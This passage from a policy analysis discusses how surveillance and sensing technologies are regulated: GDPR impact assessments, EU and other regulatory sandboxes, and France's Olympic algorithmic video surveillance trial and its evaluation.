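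Bridges lost on proportionality because the court considered the effect on him slight, and held that a slight effect does not become weightier because many other people experience it. By that reasoning, scanning 12,500 faces for each wanted person at the station would be given little weight if the company deleted the scans at once. This seems reasonable for two brief deployments, but less so for pervasive sensing, where much of the harm comes from scanning the same people in one place after another.

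South Wales Police resumed live face recognition in 2022 with new policies. The ruling had made the force justify the technology better but not abandon it, which is roughly what an assessment is for. However, the ruling came more than two and a half years after the first scan Bridges complained about, so the flawed assessment had prevented nothing in the meantime.

### What reviewers have found

The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments, so outsiders mostly see the ones that public bodies release or that lead to a dispute. The released ones may be better than average because their writers expected them to be read, and the disputed ones may be worse because something went wrong. The available evidence cannot show how good a typical private company's assessment is.

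Reviews of public bodies have found both missing assessments and weak ones. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that Dutch central government organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used, though some of those systems were probably harmless. Fussey and Murray studied a riskier technology, live face recognition. They found little sign that London's police had tried to identify harms to human rights, or establish that they needed the technology, before they began trials of it.

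New York's experience suggests that requiring police to publish documents is not enough to make them informative. Since 2020 a city law has required the police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology and invite comments, but it does not give the city council a vote on the technology. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police found that the policies relied heavily on general, repeated wording. Some also covered several technologies, which made it hard to tell what a particular device could do.

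Newer findings from Britain are mixed. In August 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, published an audit of face recognition at South Wales Police and Gwent Police, and was largely satisfied with their safeguards. This suggests a court defeat followed by outside scrutiny can improve practice.

In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software British police use to search recorded images against custody photographs. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police leaders had earlier ordered a stricter setting to reduce the bias, but withdrew the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The police had the test results when they withdrew the order, and they did not need approval from anyone outside the police.

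### Paperwork, and how to make it matter

Critics often describe impact assessments as paperwork that an interested party writes about its own project, and they are largely right. By the time a company writes the assessment, it has often chosen a supplier and promised the product to customers, so the author is under pressure to find risks that a few extra safeguards can address. An author who concludes that the project should not go ahead may also have to tell their own manager.

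But the organisation usually knows the system better than anyone else, and some problems are easy to fix once somebody writes them down. If the company behind a home automation platform had been required to list every sensor reading it received and explain why it needed each one, it might well have adopted something like Chi and colleagues' filter. An outsider could not have made that list without the company's help. It therefore makes more sense for the organisation to do the assessment and for others to check it than for others to do it instead.

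Publishing an impact assessment is the cheapest way to check it, because journalists, researchers and competitors can notice that a company has left out bystanders or ignored an obvious alternative. A company can reasonably withhold security details and trade secrets, but could still publish the system's purpose, its false-alert rate, the alternatives the company rejected and the risks that remain. The New York policies show that the law would have to require these specifics.

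Outside review costs more but can find problems that the organisation would prefer not to look for. In 2018 the Dutch government published an assessment by outside consultants of the data that Microsoft's Office software sent back to the company. The consultants identified several high risks, and Microsoft agreed to changes. Microsoft wanted to keep the government as a customer, which gave the government leverage that bystanders lack over a maker of camera glasses.

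Compulsory outside review would also be a fixed cost, so it would burden small companies most. A €20,000 review would take a quarter of what the small doorbell company earns before compliance costs. It would be fairer to require a review only when a system identifies people or reaches a certain number of bystanders, and to exempt a small maker of simple motion sensors.

The strongest remedy is to let someone outside the organisation refuse permission. Without that power, an organisation can clearly describe a harm in an excellent assessment and then cause it anyway. But requiring a regulator to approve every assessment would create the general permission system that Thierer opposes, and the regulator's staff would probably spend most of their time on harmless projects. The power to refuse is easiest to justify for systems such as the station's, which scan thousands of people who can't practically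 avoid them.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR's trigger

The Digital Omnibus would keep high risk as the GDPR's general test, but change who decides which uses meet it. Each national authority must currently publish a list of uses that require an assessment, and may also list uses that do not. A company that sells sensors in several EU countries therefore has to check several lists.

The Commission proposed replacing these with EU-wide lists, a common template and a common method. The EDPB would prepare them within nine months of the new law's application, and the Commission could revise them before giving them legal force. EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) supports common lists but warns that Commission control could politicise technical judgements about risk. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor also want the EDPB to be in charge,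 according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*.

The June draft from the Council of the EU largely adopts this view. The EDPB would establish and publish the lists itself, and they would replace the national lists without the Commission having to adopt them. The Commission could give the common template legal force, but only as the EDPB had written it. Both versions require a review at least every three years. Common lists would reduce legal costs, particularly for small companies, but a mistaken exemption would apply across the EU. Three years is also a long time between reviews when a software update can add face recognition to a product.

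The classification that determines who must write an assessment could also affect who learns that an organisation is collecting their data. Under both versions, an organisation with a direct and clearly limited relationship with its customers could sometimes skip the usual privacy notice, but not if its use of their data was likely to be high-risk. Most bystanders have no direct relationship with the organisation, so this exemption should not normally deprive them of a notice.

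In April 2026, without waiting for the new law, the EDPB adopted a draft impact assessment template. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) describes it as voluntary for organisations. After a consultation that ended in June, national authorities were to adopt the template or align their own with it. d.pia.lab, a research group in Brussels, welcomed it as a step towards more consistent assessments. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* explains that the form requires an organisation to reassess the risk that remains after its safeguards and record a decision of approval, conditional approval, rejection or referral to the regulator. Including rejection is useful, though the organisation still decides whether to choose it.

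## Regulatory sandboxes: supervised trials before full release

An impact assessment predicts how a system will affect people, and a trial can show whether the prediction was right. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited test of a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with an exemption from particular rules. The company learns what the law requires, and the regulator sees the product at work before it goes on general sale. Sandboxes could therefore supply evidence that is missing when a sensing technology is new, but so far they have supplied very little.

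### A model from finance

The idea of a regulatory sandbox came from Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, put it into practice in 2016 (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). Start-ups were developing digital services that the existing rules were not written for, and the FCA wanted more competition in finance.

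Applicants had to show that their product was new, would benefit consumers and was ready to test, and that they needed the FCA's help to test it. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those tested their products. The FCA could grant a restricted licence for a small number of customers, give individual advice, waive some of its own rules, or promise not to act against a firm that kept to the agreed terms. Each firm also needed a plan for ending its test without harming customers.

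These safeguards suit finance better than sensors. People who try a new payment app have signed up for it, so the firm can warn them beforehand and refund them if something goes wrong. But a sensor records the movements of visitors who haven't signed up, and a refund would not retrieve a recording that others have copied.

### Advice or exemption

The word "sandbox" covers two arrangements. In an advisory sandbox, every law still applies, and the regulator helps the company comply. In the other kind, the regulator suspends a rule for the length of the test, as South Korea does for some new products. Many schemes combine the two, and Ahern notes that some financial regulators do not say whether they are willing to relax any rules.

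This makes sandboxes hard even to count. Ahern lists financial sandboxes in 19 EU countries, about 70% of the total. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) separates supervised live tests from advisory programmes, legal exemptions and innovation hubs, which are essentially help desks for new firms. It finds sandboxes in only 11 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU.

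Regulators can learn from exemptions, but not from advice, whether they need a rule. If a law required written consent from every visitor to a home with sensors, for example, only a test without such consent could show whether visitors minded its absence. But visitors would lose that protection during the test.

Data protection authorities can't waive the GDPR, so they use their sandboxes to give advice. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) worked with Yoti, a company whose software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face. Yoti wanted the software to work for younger children. The ICO concluded that the pictures were not sensitive biometric data in this case, because the software did not identify anyone. Ordinary privacy rules still applied. The ICO published its conclusion, so it was useful to Yoti's competitors too.

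Norway's data protection authority advised Doorkeeper, a company that wanted to make video surveillance less intrusive. Its software was to mask the people in the picture and reveal them only when it detected an incident. The authority saw potential in the masking but did not treat it as a reason to allow cameras where a customer had no lawful ground for them. Both projects were mainly legal exercises that usefully clarified how the law applied to a design, but they did not measure what happened to people who walked past the cameras.

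### A fall detector in an AI Act sandbox

The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every EU country to set up at least one AI sandbox or join an existing one. The company with the Wi-Fi fall detector might apply to one if it wants to try the device in 50 homes before selling it. The AI Act's sandboxes also mainly offer advice, with some protection from fines.

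The company first applies to the national authority. Participation is voluntary, and small companies have priority and normally pay nothing. The authority has to judge how innovative the detector is, which is unfamiliar work for officials who usually check whether products are lawful. When Spain chose its first participants, innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the score. Ahern reports that the OECD recommends sandboxes for products that are nearly finished. That is sensible for a legal test, but by then the company may have already made the choices that matter most for privacy, such as whether readings leave the home.

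The company and the authority then agree on a written plan. For the fall detector, it might limit the test to six months, let every resident keep their usual alarm button, and set the number of missed falls that would end the trial. It should also cover what the company will tell visitors. Because the detector handles personal data, the data protection authority has to help supervise how the test handles that data.

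During the test, the authority gives guidance and looks for risks to safety and fundamental rights. The company must reduce any significant risk. If it cannot, the authority can suspend or end the test, and must inform the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI.

Suppose the data protection authority advises that a notice on the front door is enough to inform visitors, and a court later decides that it was not. If the company kept to the plan and followed the advice in good faith, nobody may fine it under the AI Act or the GDPR. The GDPR protection applies because the data protection authority took part in the supervision and gave guidance. Without its involvement, the company could still face a GDPR fine. Either way, the company remains liable to third parties, so a visitor who suffered damage could sue.

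Protection from fines is much narrower than an exemption from the rules. Ahern thinks the relevant parts of the AI Act probably still apply inside the sandbox, since otherwise lawmakers would not have needed to rule out fines for breaking them. She also expects the continuing liability for harm to put some companies off taking part. But removing it would leave people injured by a failed experiment to bear the losses themselves.

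The company might also want to train the detector on recordings that a hospital had collected for another purpose. Article 59 allows this in a sandbox for certain projects in the public interest. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), the company must need the data, keep them secure, not share them with outsiders and delete them afterwards. The processing also must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) describes as particularly challenging. For example, a council could not use the results to decide that a patient should no longer live alone. A live alert that sends a carer to someone's home is arguably such a measure too, so the trial in the 50 homes would need another legal basis, such as consent.

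At the end of the test, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the lessons learned. The bodies that assess and supervise AI products must consider the report favourably, which should speed up their work. But the report does not certify the detector, and the company still has to complete the normal assessment. The public may never see the report, because both the company and the authority have to agree to publish it.

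### Trials outside a sandbox

The company could also test the detector in real homes without joining a sandbox. Under the original rules, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the company submits a test plan to the authority that supervises AI products and, in most cases, registers the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an actual decision. The authority may fail to answer because it is too busy to read the plan, so this rule gives the least protection where supervision is weakest.

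The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. The company has to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, report serious incidents, and pay for any damage under ordinary liability law. The authority may inspect the test without warning.

The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. This is easy with a false alarm, because a carer can check on the resident and leave, but nobody can undo the harm of a missed fall after the resident has spent a night on the floor. A careful authority would therefore insist that the existing alarm stay in place, even though this makes the test less like ordinary use.

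Participants must give informed consent, and *Article 61* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the company to inform them clearly beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. Law enforcement tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people they cover, and the data must be deleted.

These tests originally covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as biometrics and employment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows that the 2026 amendments extended them to AI in many regulated products. For other products, such as cars and aircraft, a new provision lets each country decide whether to permit the tests and under what conditions.

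That provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* alongside the AI Act's definitions, helps explain a gap in the consent rule. The Act defines the "subject" of a real-world test as a person who participates in it. The residents of the 50 homes clearly participate, but a plumber who disturbs the Wi-Fi signals for an hour probably does not. The company therefore probably would not need his consent under the AI Act, although the GDPR would still protect him if the signals could identify him.

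### Slow progress in Europe

EU member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their AI sandboxes. Ahern examined their public plans as of June 2025 and found one sandbox in operation, in Spain. Five other countries were preparing one, four had announced that they intended to open one, and 16 had published no detailed plans. The count leaves out Greece, the 27th member state.

Ahern placed Denmark among the 16, but a month earlier *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* had described the Danish sandbox as operational. The two probably differ on whether to count the sandbox on AI and the GDPR that Denmark's data protection authority already ran. Germany has instead tried a simulation, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* lists as a pilot project.

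Spain received 44 applications for its AI sandbox and selected 12 high-risk systems, and its first test environment opened in April 2025. Several of the systems involve sensing, including one that recognises faces, one that verifies people's ages, and one that gives early warning of incidents in crowds. Spain's data protection and medicines authorities help supervise. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency used the experience to publish guidelines for other companies, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The guidelines may help many more companies than the sandbox did, but they do not measure whether the 12 systems became safer.

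The 2026 amendments moved the deadline for opening sandboxes to 2 August 2027. The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III begin four months later. A company that entered a sandbox on that deadline and tested for six months would therefore finish after the duties it was preparing for had taken effect.

The AI Office may now also open its own sandbox for systems it supervises. The Council of the EU noted that the Commission planned this sandbox for 2028. With some exceptions, the European Parliament and Council made the office responsible for systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group. An assistant in smart glasses that runs on the manufacturer's own model could therefore be a candidate.

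On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, not only those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Countries should set clear conditions on who may take part, who is liable, how authorities protect confidential information and how a product gets to market afterwards. They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm, and should help companies test across borders.

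The principles are a recommendation, so no country has to follow them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) nevertheless presents the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could happen if many countries tested the same exemption and reported similar results. The recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results. However, the Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Dutch government note (1848.nl, *Fiche*, 2026).

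### Utah's agreements and the SANDBOX Act

American sandboxes for AI rely more on relief from rules. In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which negotiates a separate agreement with each company. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it, and specify when the company must compensate users. It lasts up to 12 months, can be extended once for the same length of time, and covers only state law.

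In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic would renew certain prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software worked alone. This is a good model for sensing trials, because the safeguards relax only after doctors have checked a fixed number of real decisions. Utah's programme can also lead to stricter law. The office that runs it studied mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the state passed a law restricting what such chatbots may do with users' data.

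At the federal level, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports AI sandboxes throughout the United States, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify federal regulations. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how they would limit them. A waiver would last two years, and the office could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

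| Scheme | Relief for the company | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial sandbox | Restricted licence, advice, some waivers | Usually a few months | The financial regulator |
| EU AI Act sandbox | Advice, and no fines for breaches in good faith | Set in the plan | The national authority |
| Utah | Lower fines and time to correct violations | 12 months, plus one extension | The state's AI office |
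| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waived or modified federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten | The White House science office, after consulting agencies |

Supporters argue that many federal rules predate modern AI and needlessly obstruct useful products. Companies would remain responsible for harm, and regular reports would show Congress which rules it could safely change. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, criticises the bill as a way for companies to escape rules that protect the public. The White House could overrule an agency that objected to a waiver, and the office could assume that an agency had no objection if it missed its deadline.

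The criticism is strongest on the time limit. A company rarely needs ten years to find out whether a rule is necessary, and by then its product would be well established and hard to withdraw. The supporters' argument is better for drugs or aircraft, where federal rules block a product until an agency approves it. The bill would change little for camera glasses, since they need no federal permit and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to waive.

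### More money for participants

The best evidence that sandboxes help companies comes from British finance. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that did not. Because the FCA admitted firms in successive groups, the study could separate the effect of entry from a general boom in fintech. After entry, participants raised about 15% more capital relative to the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and obtain patents. The paper attributes the extra funding to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

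*AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* repeats a much larger figure, that firms that completed tests in the British sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. It also repeats that the FCA authorised firms from the sandbox 40% faster than usual. It gives no method for either number. The investment figure is very unlikely to measure the sandbox's own effect, because the FCA picked promising firms and the figure covers only those that finished successfully.

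Comparing sandbox participants with other firms can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 firms apply, of which 40 are strong and 60 are weak. A strong firm has a 60% chance of raising money and a weak one has a 20% chance. The regulator admits 25 strong firms, and the sandbox has no effect on anyone. About 15 of the 25 participants raise money, or 60%. Of the other 75 firms, about 21 do (9 of the 15 strong firms and 12 of the 60 weak ones), or 28%. Participants are more than twice as likely to raise money only because the regulator chose strong firms.

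Cornelli and colleagues compare firms over time, which removes much of this bias because a firm that was always strong was already strong before it entered the sandbox. The comparison cannot remove all of it, since a firm may apply just when its product is ready to grow and might have attracted investors then anyway. The study also measures only the firms' success, so it does not show whether customers were safer.

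There is no comparable measurement for AI and sensing. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that it is still unclear whether AI sandboxes can deliver both innovation and safety. Ahern finds little empirical research on how well sandboxes of any kind work, and the World Bank has reported mixed views among policymakers on whether they increase competition. Spain could compare its 12 participants with the 32 applicants it turned down, but the groups are small and the authority chose the participants deliberately. It would be better to draw lots when qualified applicants outnumber places. The authority could then compare both groups' error rates and complaints a year after release, as well as the money they raised.

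### Too few places and too few staff

Supervision takes a lot of staff time, which limits how many firms a sandbox can admit. Spain's sandbox had room for barely a quarter of its applicants, and a country with hundreds of AI start-ups would turn away a far larger share. A sandbox can therefore give its participants an advantage over equally good competitors who did not get in. The World Bank found that innovation hubs may answer questions from many more small firms, and sooner.

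Another remedy is to publish what was learned from each test. CIPL (2025), a think tank on data policy, recommends that regulators publish exit reports or summaries. The AI Act requires national authorities to publish annual reports or extracts from them, but lets a company veto publication of its own exit report. A company can reasonably keep its source code secret, but it has a much weaker claim to secrecy about how often its sensor failed, particularly if public officials helped to find out.

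The shortage of expertise may be harder to fix than the shortage of places. To supervise the fall detector, an authority needs people who understand radio signals, medical devices, privacy law and the care of frail patients. The AI Act requires countries to provide sufficient resources, but a small country may not have enough of these specialists to hire. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, propose that countries run joint sandboxes and pool their staff. They suggest dividing the places among the participating countries, either in advance or in proportion to applications, so that companies from one country do not take them all.

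Joint sandboxes would also make it harder for companies to choose the most lenient country. A company that wants to sell throughout the EU can test wherever the authority is least strict, and authorities that hope to attract start-ups have a reason to be lenient. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the AI Act, to set common rules. The Commission published a draft in December 2025. These rules should make written procedures more alike, but some authorities could still apply them less strictly than others.

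A company may also present its participation in a sandbox as official approval. Critics of financial sandboxes call this "risk-washing" because it can make a product seem safer than anyone has shown it to be. The AI Act limits the problem by not treating an exit report as proof of compliance. Some researchers would instead give successful participants a presumption of compliance, so that they don't have to repeat the same tests. That would make sandboxes more attractive, but it would also let an understaffed authority approve products that it had seen in 50 homes. A narrower solution is for assessors to accept individual test results, such as the rate of missed falls, and for authorities to ban participants from advertising the sandbox as an endorsement.

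### What fifty homes cannot show

A small trial can find frequent problems but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose the fall detector causes serious harm in one home in 1,000 over six months, for example because an abusive relative uses its data to follow the resident's movements. The probability that a trial in 50 homes includes at least one such case is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. If five million homes then installed the detector, the harm would occur in about 5,000 of them within six months.

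The company would need about 3,000 homes to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A trial of that size would expose about three households to serious harm, and the company would still learn of the harm only if somebody recognised and reported it. Residents might not notice that a relative was reading the data, or might be afraid to complain.

The sensible response is to expand in stages. A company could move from 50 homes to 3,000 and then to general sale, with the authority checking the results at each step, much as Utah planned to do with prescriptions. Staged trials would still miss some harms, such as those from an insurer's later use of the data, so the authority would have to restrict such uses by rule in advance.

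### People who never applied

A sandbox is an agreement between a company and a regulator that does not include the people who come into contact with the sensor. If each of the 50 homes has ten visitors in six months, the trial exposes 500 bystanders. A camera test in a shopping street could reach that number within minutes. Longo and colleagues object to how readily lawmakers experiment on human relationships, and the objection is strongest where people do not know an experiment is taking place.

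Since the company can rarely ask all bystanders for consent, a practical plan would require it to give clear notice, delete bystanders' data quickly and let visitors switch the sensor off. Switching it off is easy in a home, though the resident would lose its protection during the visit. On a street, the authority could limit the test to certain hours and keep another route open for people who want to avoid it.

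Compensation is also difficult. Ahern suggests requiring participants to insure themselves against harm to third parties, as Britain did for self-driving cars. Insurance would help a resident who broke a hip because the detector failed, but it would do less for a visitor who might never find out that the detector had revealed their presence to someone else.

The data protection authority can partly represent bystanders, and the AI Act gives it a role whenever a system handles personal data. But it can judge only whether a test is lawful, and bystanders may object even to a lawful test. The authority running the sandbox could require the company to count the bystanders, ask a sample of them what they noticed and whether they minded, and publish the answers with the exit report. For the fall detector, that would mean interviewing a few dozen visitors.

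## Temporary laws and how trials become permanent rules

A sandbox usually covers one company's product, while a temporary law permits a practice for everyone who meets its conditions. The law lasts for a fixed period and requires an evaluation before legislators renew it. Legislators can use a temporary law to test something larger than a product, such as software that analyses footage from a city's security cameras, and abandon it if the results are disappointing. In France, Article 37-1 of the Constitution lets laws include experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration.

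A temporary law that authorizes a trial states which use of a technology is permitted and limits who may carry it out, where and with what data. It also sets an end date and provides for evaluators, who should be independent of those using the technology. Legislators then decide whether to end the practice, extend the trial or make the practice permanent.

An end date shifts the burden of proof to the supporters of a temporary law. Opponents of an ordinary law need a majority to repeal it, but a temporary permission lapses unless its supporters win a second vote. An extension weakens this effect because it lets the practice continue before anyone has shown that it works.

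### What a fair test needs

Legislators should write down what counts as success before a trial begins. If a railway is testing whether software can find abandoned bags, success might mean that the software finds nine bags in ten and that at least half of its alerts are correct. If legislators wait for the results, supporters and opponents can each pick the measure that suits them.

The railway also needs a comparison, because its staff already find bags without the software. It could choose at random which stations use the software, then compare how long bags go unnoticed at stations with and without it.

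Finally, the test needs enough bags. Software that misses one bag in twenty will still find every bag in a six-bag test 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and so look perfect. In a 60-bag test, it would find them all only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Real abandoned bags may be too rare for a test that large, but staff can leave some out on purpose.

### France's Olympic camera law

Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, had bought video analysis software before any law clearly allowed them to use it. In July 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, concluded that only a specific law could authorise the police to use it on live video of public places. France enacted one on 19 May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics.

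Article 10 of that law allowed software to analyse live video at sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and on the public transport serving them. A decree listed eight things the software could flag:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles entering a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
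- sudden crowd movements
- crowds that are too dense
- fires

The law prohibited face recognition and any other use of biometric data. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about a person, and staff had to remain in control of the software. Each use needed permission from the prefect, the state's local representative, who could grant it for up to a month at a time. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025.

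Four organisations took part: the Paris police headquarters, the national railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. In *Rapport d'information*, a report for the Senate's law committee, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) count 47 deployments at about 30 events, with some 800 cameras and a total cost of around €0.9 million. The three Paris users all tested software from Wintics, while Cannes tested a rival product from Videtics.

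### Good at trespassers, bad at fires

The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), found large differences between types of event, as RATP's figures for the Olympics show. An alert counts as correct if the event happened, even if it was harmless, such as a maintenance worker walking into a tunnel.

| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false | Alerts relevant to security staff |
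|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
| Crowd too dense | 305 | 41 | 12% | 1 |

SNCF's results over 56 days of use were similar. About a quarter of its alerts for forbidden areas were false, as were about two-thirds of its alerts for abandoned objects. The software confused luggage with benches, puddles and seated people, notably homeless people. Correct alerts were often useless too. During the Olympics, 81 of the 102 objects the software correctly detected were cleaning equipment.

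The software was worst at detecting fires and falls. It reported car headlights and illuminated signs as fires, and in Cannes it once classified the pavement as a person on the ground. Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival in May 2024, people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose set off false alerts, and the software missed some police officers' guns. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen lower cameras and adjusted the settings, and the software detected the guns of soldiers on patrol.

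The software at the film festival also raised more alerts than officers could check. It raised 37,194 in 13 days, or about two a minute, and the city had assigned one officer per shift to deal with them. The officers checked 25,639, and none of these required anyone to go to the scene.

Few alerts in the trial led to action on the ground. The Paris police intervened once because of the software, and SNCF intervened seven times, mostly to deal with trespassers. RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room, and staff intervened in some of them. In Cannes, officers went to check one weapon alert and found a blunt sword won at a funfair. The committee called the software's practical value limited but real, because an alert can help an operator decide where to look even if nobody has to intervene.

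### What the trial could not measure

The first test took place at a Depeche Mode concert on 3 March 2024, but the committee did not settle its evaluation protocol until 25 July, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. The protocol listed things to measure, such as false alerts, interventions and public opinion. In its report, the committee judged the software "satisfactory" for some events and "very unsatisfactory" for others, but did not state what error rate separated the two.

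Someone who chose the measure of success after seeing RATP's figures could defend opposite conclusions about the software. If success meant that at least half of the alerts were correct, the software would pass for forbidden areas and dense crowds and fail for abandoned objects. If it meant that at least one alert in 100 was relevant to security staff, only abandoned objects would pass, with two relevant alerts out of 193, though two is far too few to rely on.

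The users also rarely checked what the software had missed, which requires someone to watch the same video and note every event. The committee repeatedly asked users to check a sample, but only some did, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to test the software by staging intrusions or leaving bags behind. RATP considered testing crowd movements in a closed station with only its own employees, but decided against it because it was unsure whether the law's limits, which were meant to protect the public, allowed this.

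There was no proper comparison either. During the Olympics, so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers were on site that they would have noticed most problems anyway. RATP could have set up a comparison fairly easily. It used 830 cameras during the Games but analysed only about 300 at a time, and changed the selection every two or three days to suit the event schedule. If it had chosen at random from equally suitable cameras, it could have compared how quickly staff found trespassers with and without the software.

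Some types of event produced too few cases to judge the software's accuracy. The Paris police recorded two alerts for crowd movements during the Paralympics, both correct. Software whose alerts are right only half the time would get two out of two correct in a quarter of trials. Users had also often set high thresholds to avoid false alerts, so an absence of alerts could mean either that the crowds were calm or that the thresholds were too high for the software to flag much.

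The committee was only partly independent. Thirteen members came from outside the user organisations, including four members of parliament, and ten came from the police, transport companies and other public bodies with an interest in the technology. Most of the committee's figures came from the users. The figures may still be accurate, and many are unflattering to the users, but an outside team with its own access to the video could have answered more of the committee's questions.

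### From a lapsed trial to a second one

In February 2025 Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial with better training, clearer information for the public and a stronger evaluation. All four users wanted the system made permanent or at least continued. Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, had told members of parliament in September 2024 that he strongly favoured renewal. He also sat on the evaluation committee and was interior minister by December 2025.

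The permission lapsed on 31 March 2025. The government then included a renewal in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. According to *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* (Riotton, 2025), a report for the National Assembly, Article 35 of the bill would restart the trial on the same terms until 31 December 2027. The Senate had added a clause to guarantee the evaluation committee's independence and another to let more local government staff see the alerts under a police officer's supervision.

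The new end date falls more than two years before the Games the bill is about. Riotton thought this was probably because the Constitution requires experiments to be limited in time. She supported the extension but wanted the police to use it for tests in the Alps, for example at the 2027 cycling world championships, because open mountain sites differ greatly from metro corridors.

The left-wing opposition wanted to end the experiment. In *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, a written question to the interior minister, Lahmar argued that extending a trial that had not proved its worth would normalise the practice and open the way to face recognition. Other members of Lahmar's party tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to ban the software everywhere. A fallback amendment would have required prefects to publish each permission at least 48 hours before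 it took effect. This was reasonable, because the Paris police had published one of their Olympic permissions only after the software was running, so no one could challenge it in court beforehand.

The Assemblée nationale adopted the final bill, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), on 3 February 2026, and the Sénat adopted it two days later. In the summer of 2026, the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of another law, "RIPOST", which gives the police wider powers. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the law, lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the main measures in its summary, *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The December 2027 end date may therefore already be out of date.

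### South Korea: from exemptions to general law

South Korea instead exempts individual projects. *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (Kwon [권], 2026), a news column by a patent attorney, describes two exemptions that the science ministry granted on 6 May 2026. One covers an AI system for treating severe injuries. Because many trauma patients arrive unconscious, the hospital may film them without asking first if it seeks consent afterwards and removes identifying details. The other lets makers of delivery robots use original street video to make the robots safer. Blurring faces probably removes useful cues, such as whether a pedestrian has seen the robot.

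On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly in Seoul passed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act that moves part of this practice into general law. As Kwon explains, a developer may use personal data to build AI under these conditions:

- The developer collected the data lawfully.
- Pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be good enough.
- The project serves a public interest or a social need.
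- The developer takes stronger safety measures than usual.
- The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, reviews and approves the use.

The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so it cannot apply before late February 2027. Until then, projects that need original video or voice recordings depend on individual exemptions.

The amendment is stricter than the EU's proposed rule on legitimate interest because it requires approval from the Korean regulator, which can refuse a project whose benefits are mainly commercial. Under the EU rule, an AI company would weigh people's interests against its own. Still, the pedestrians in a robot's video have no obvious role in the Korean procedure. Kwon points out that patients and pedestrians never applied to take part in these experiments.

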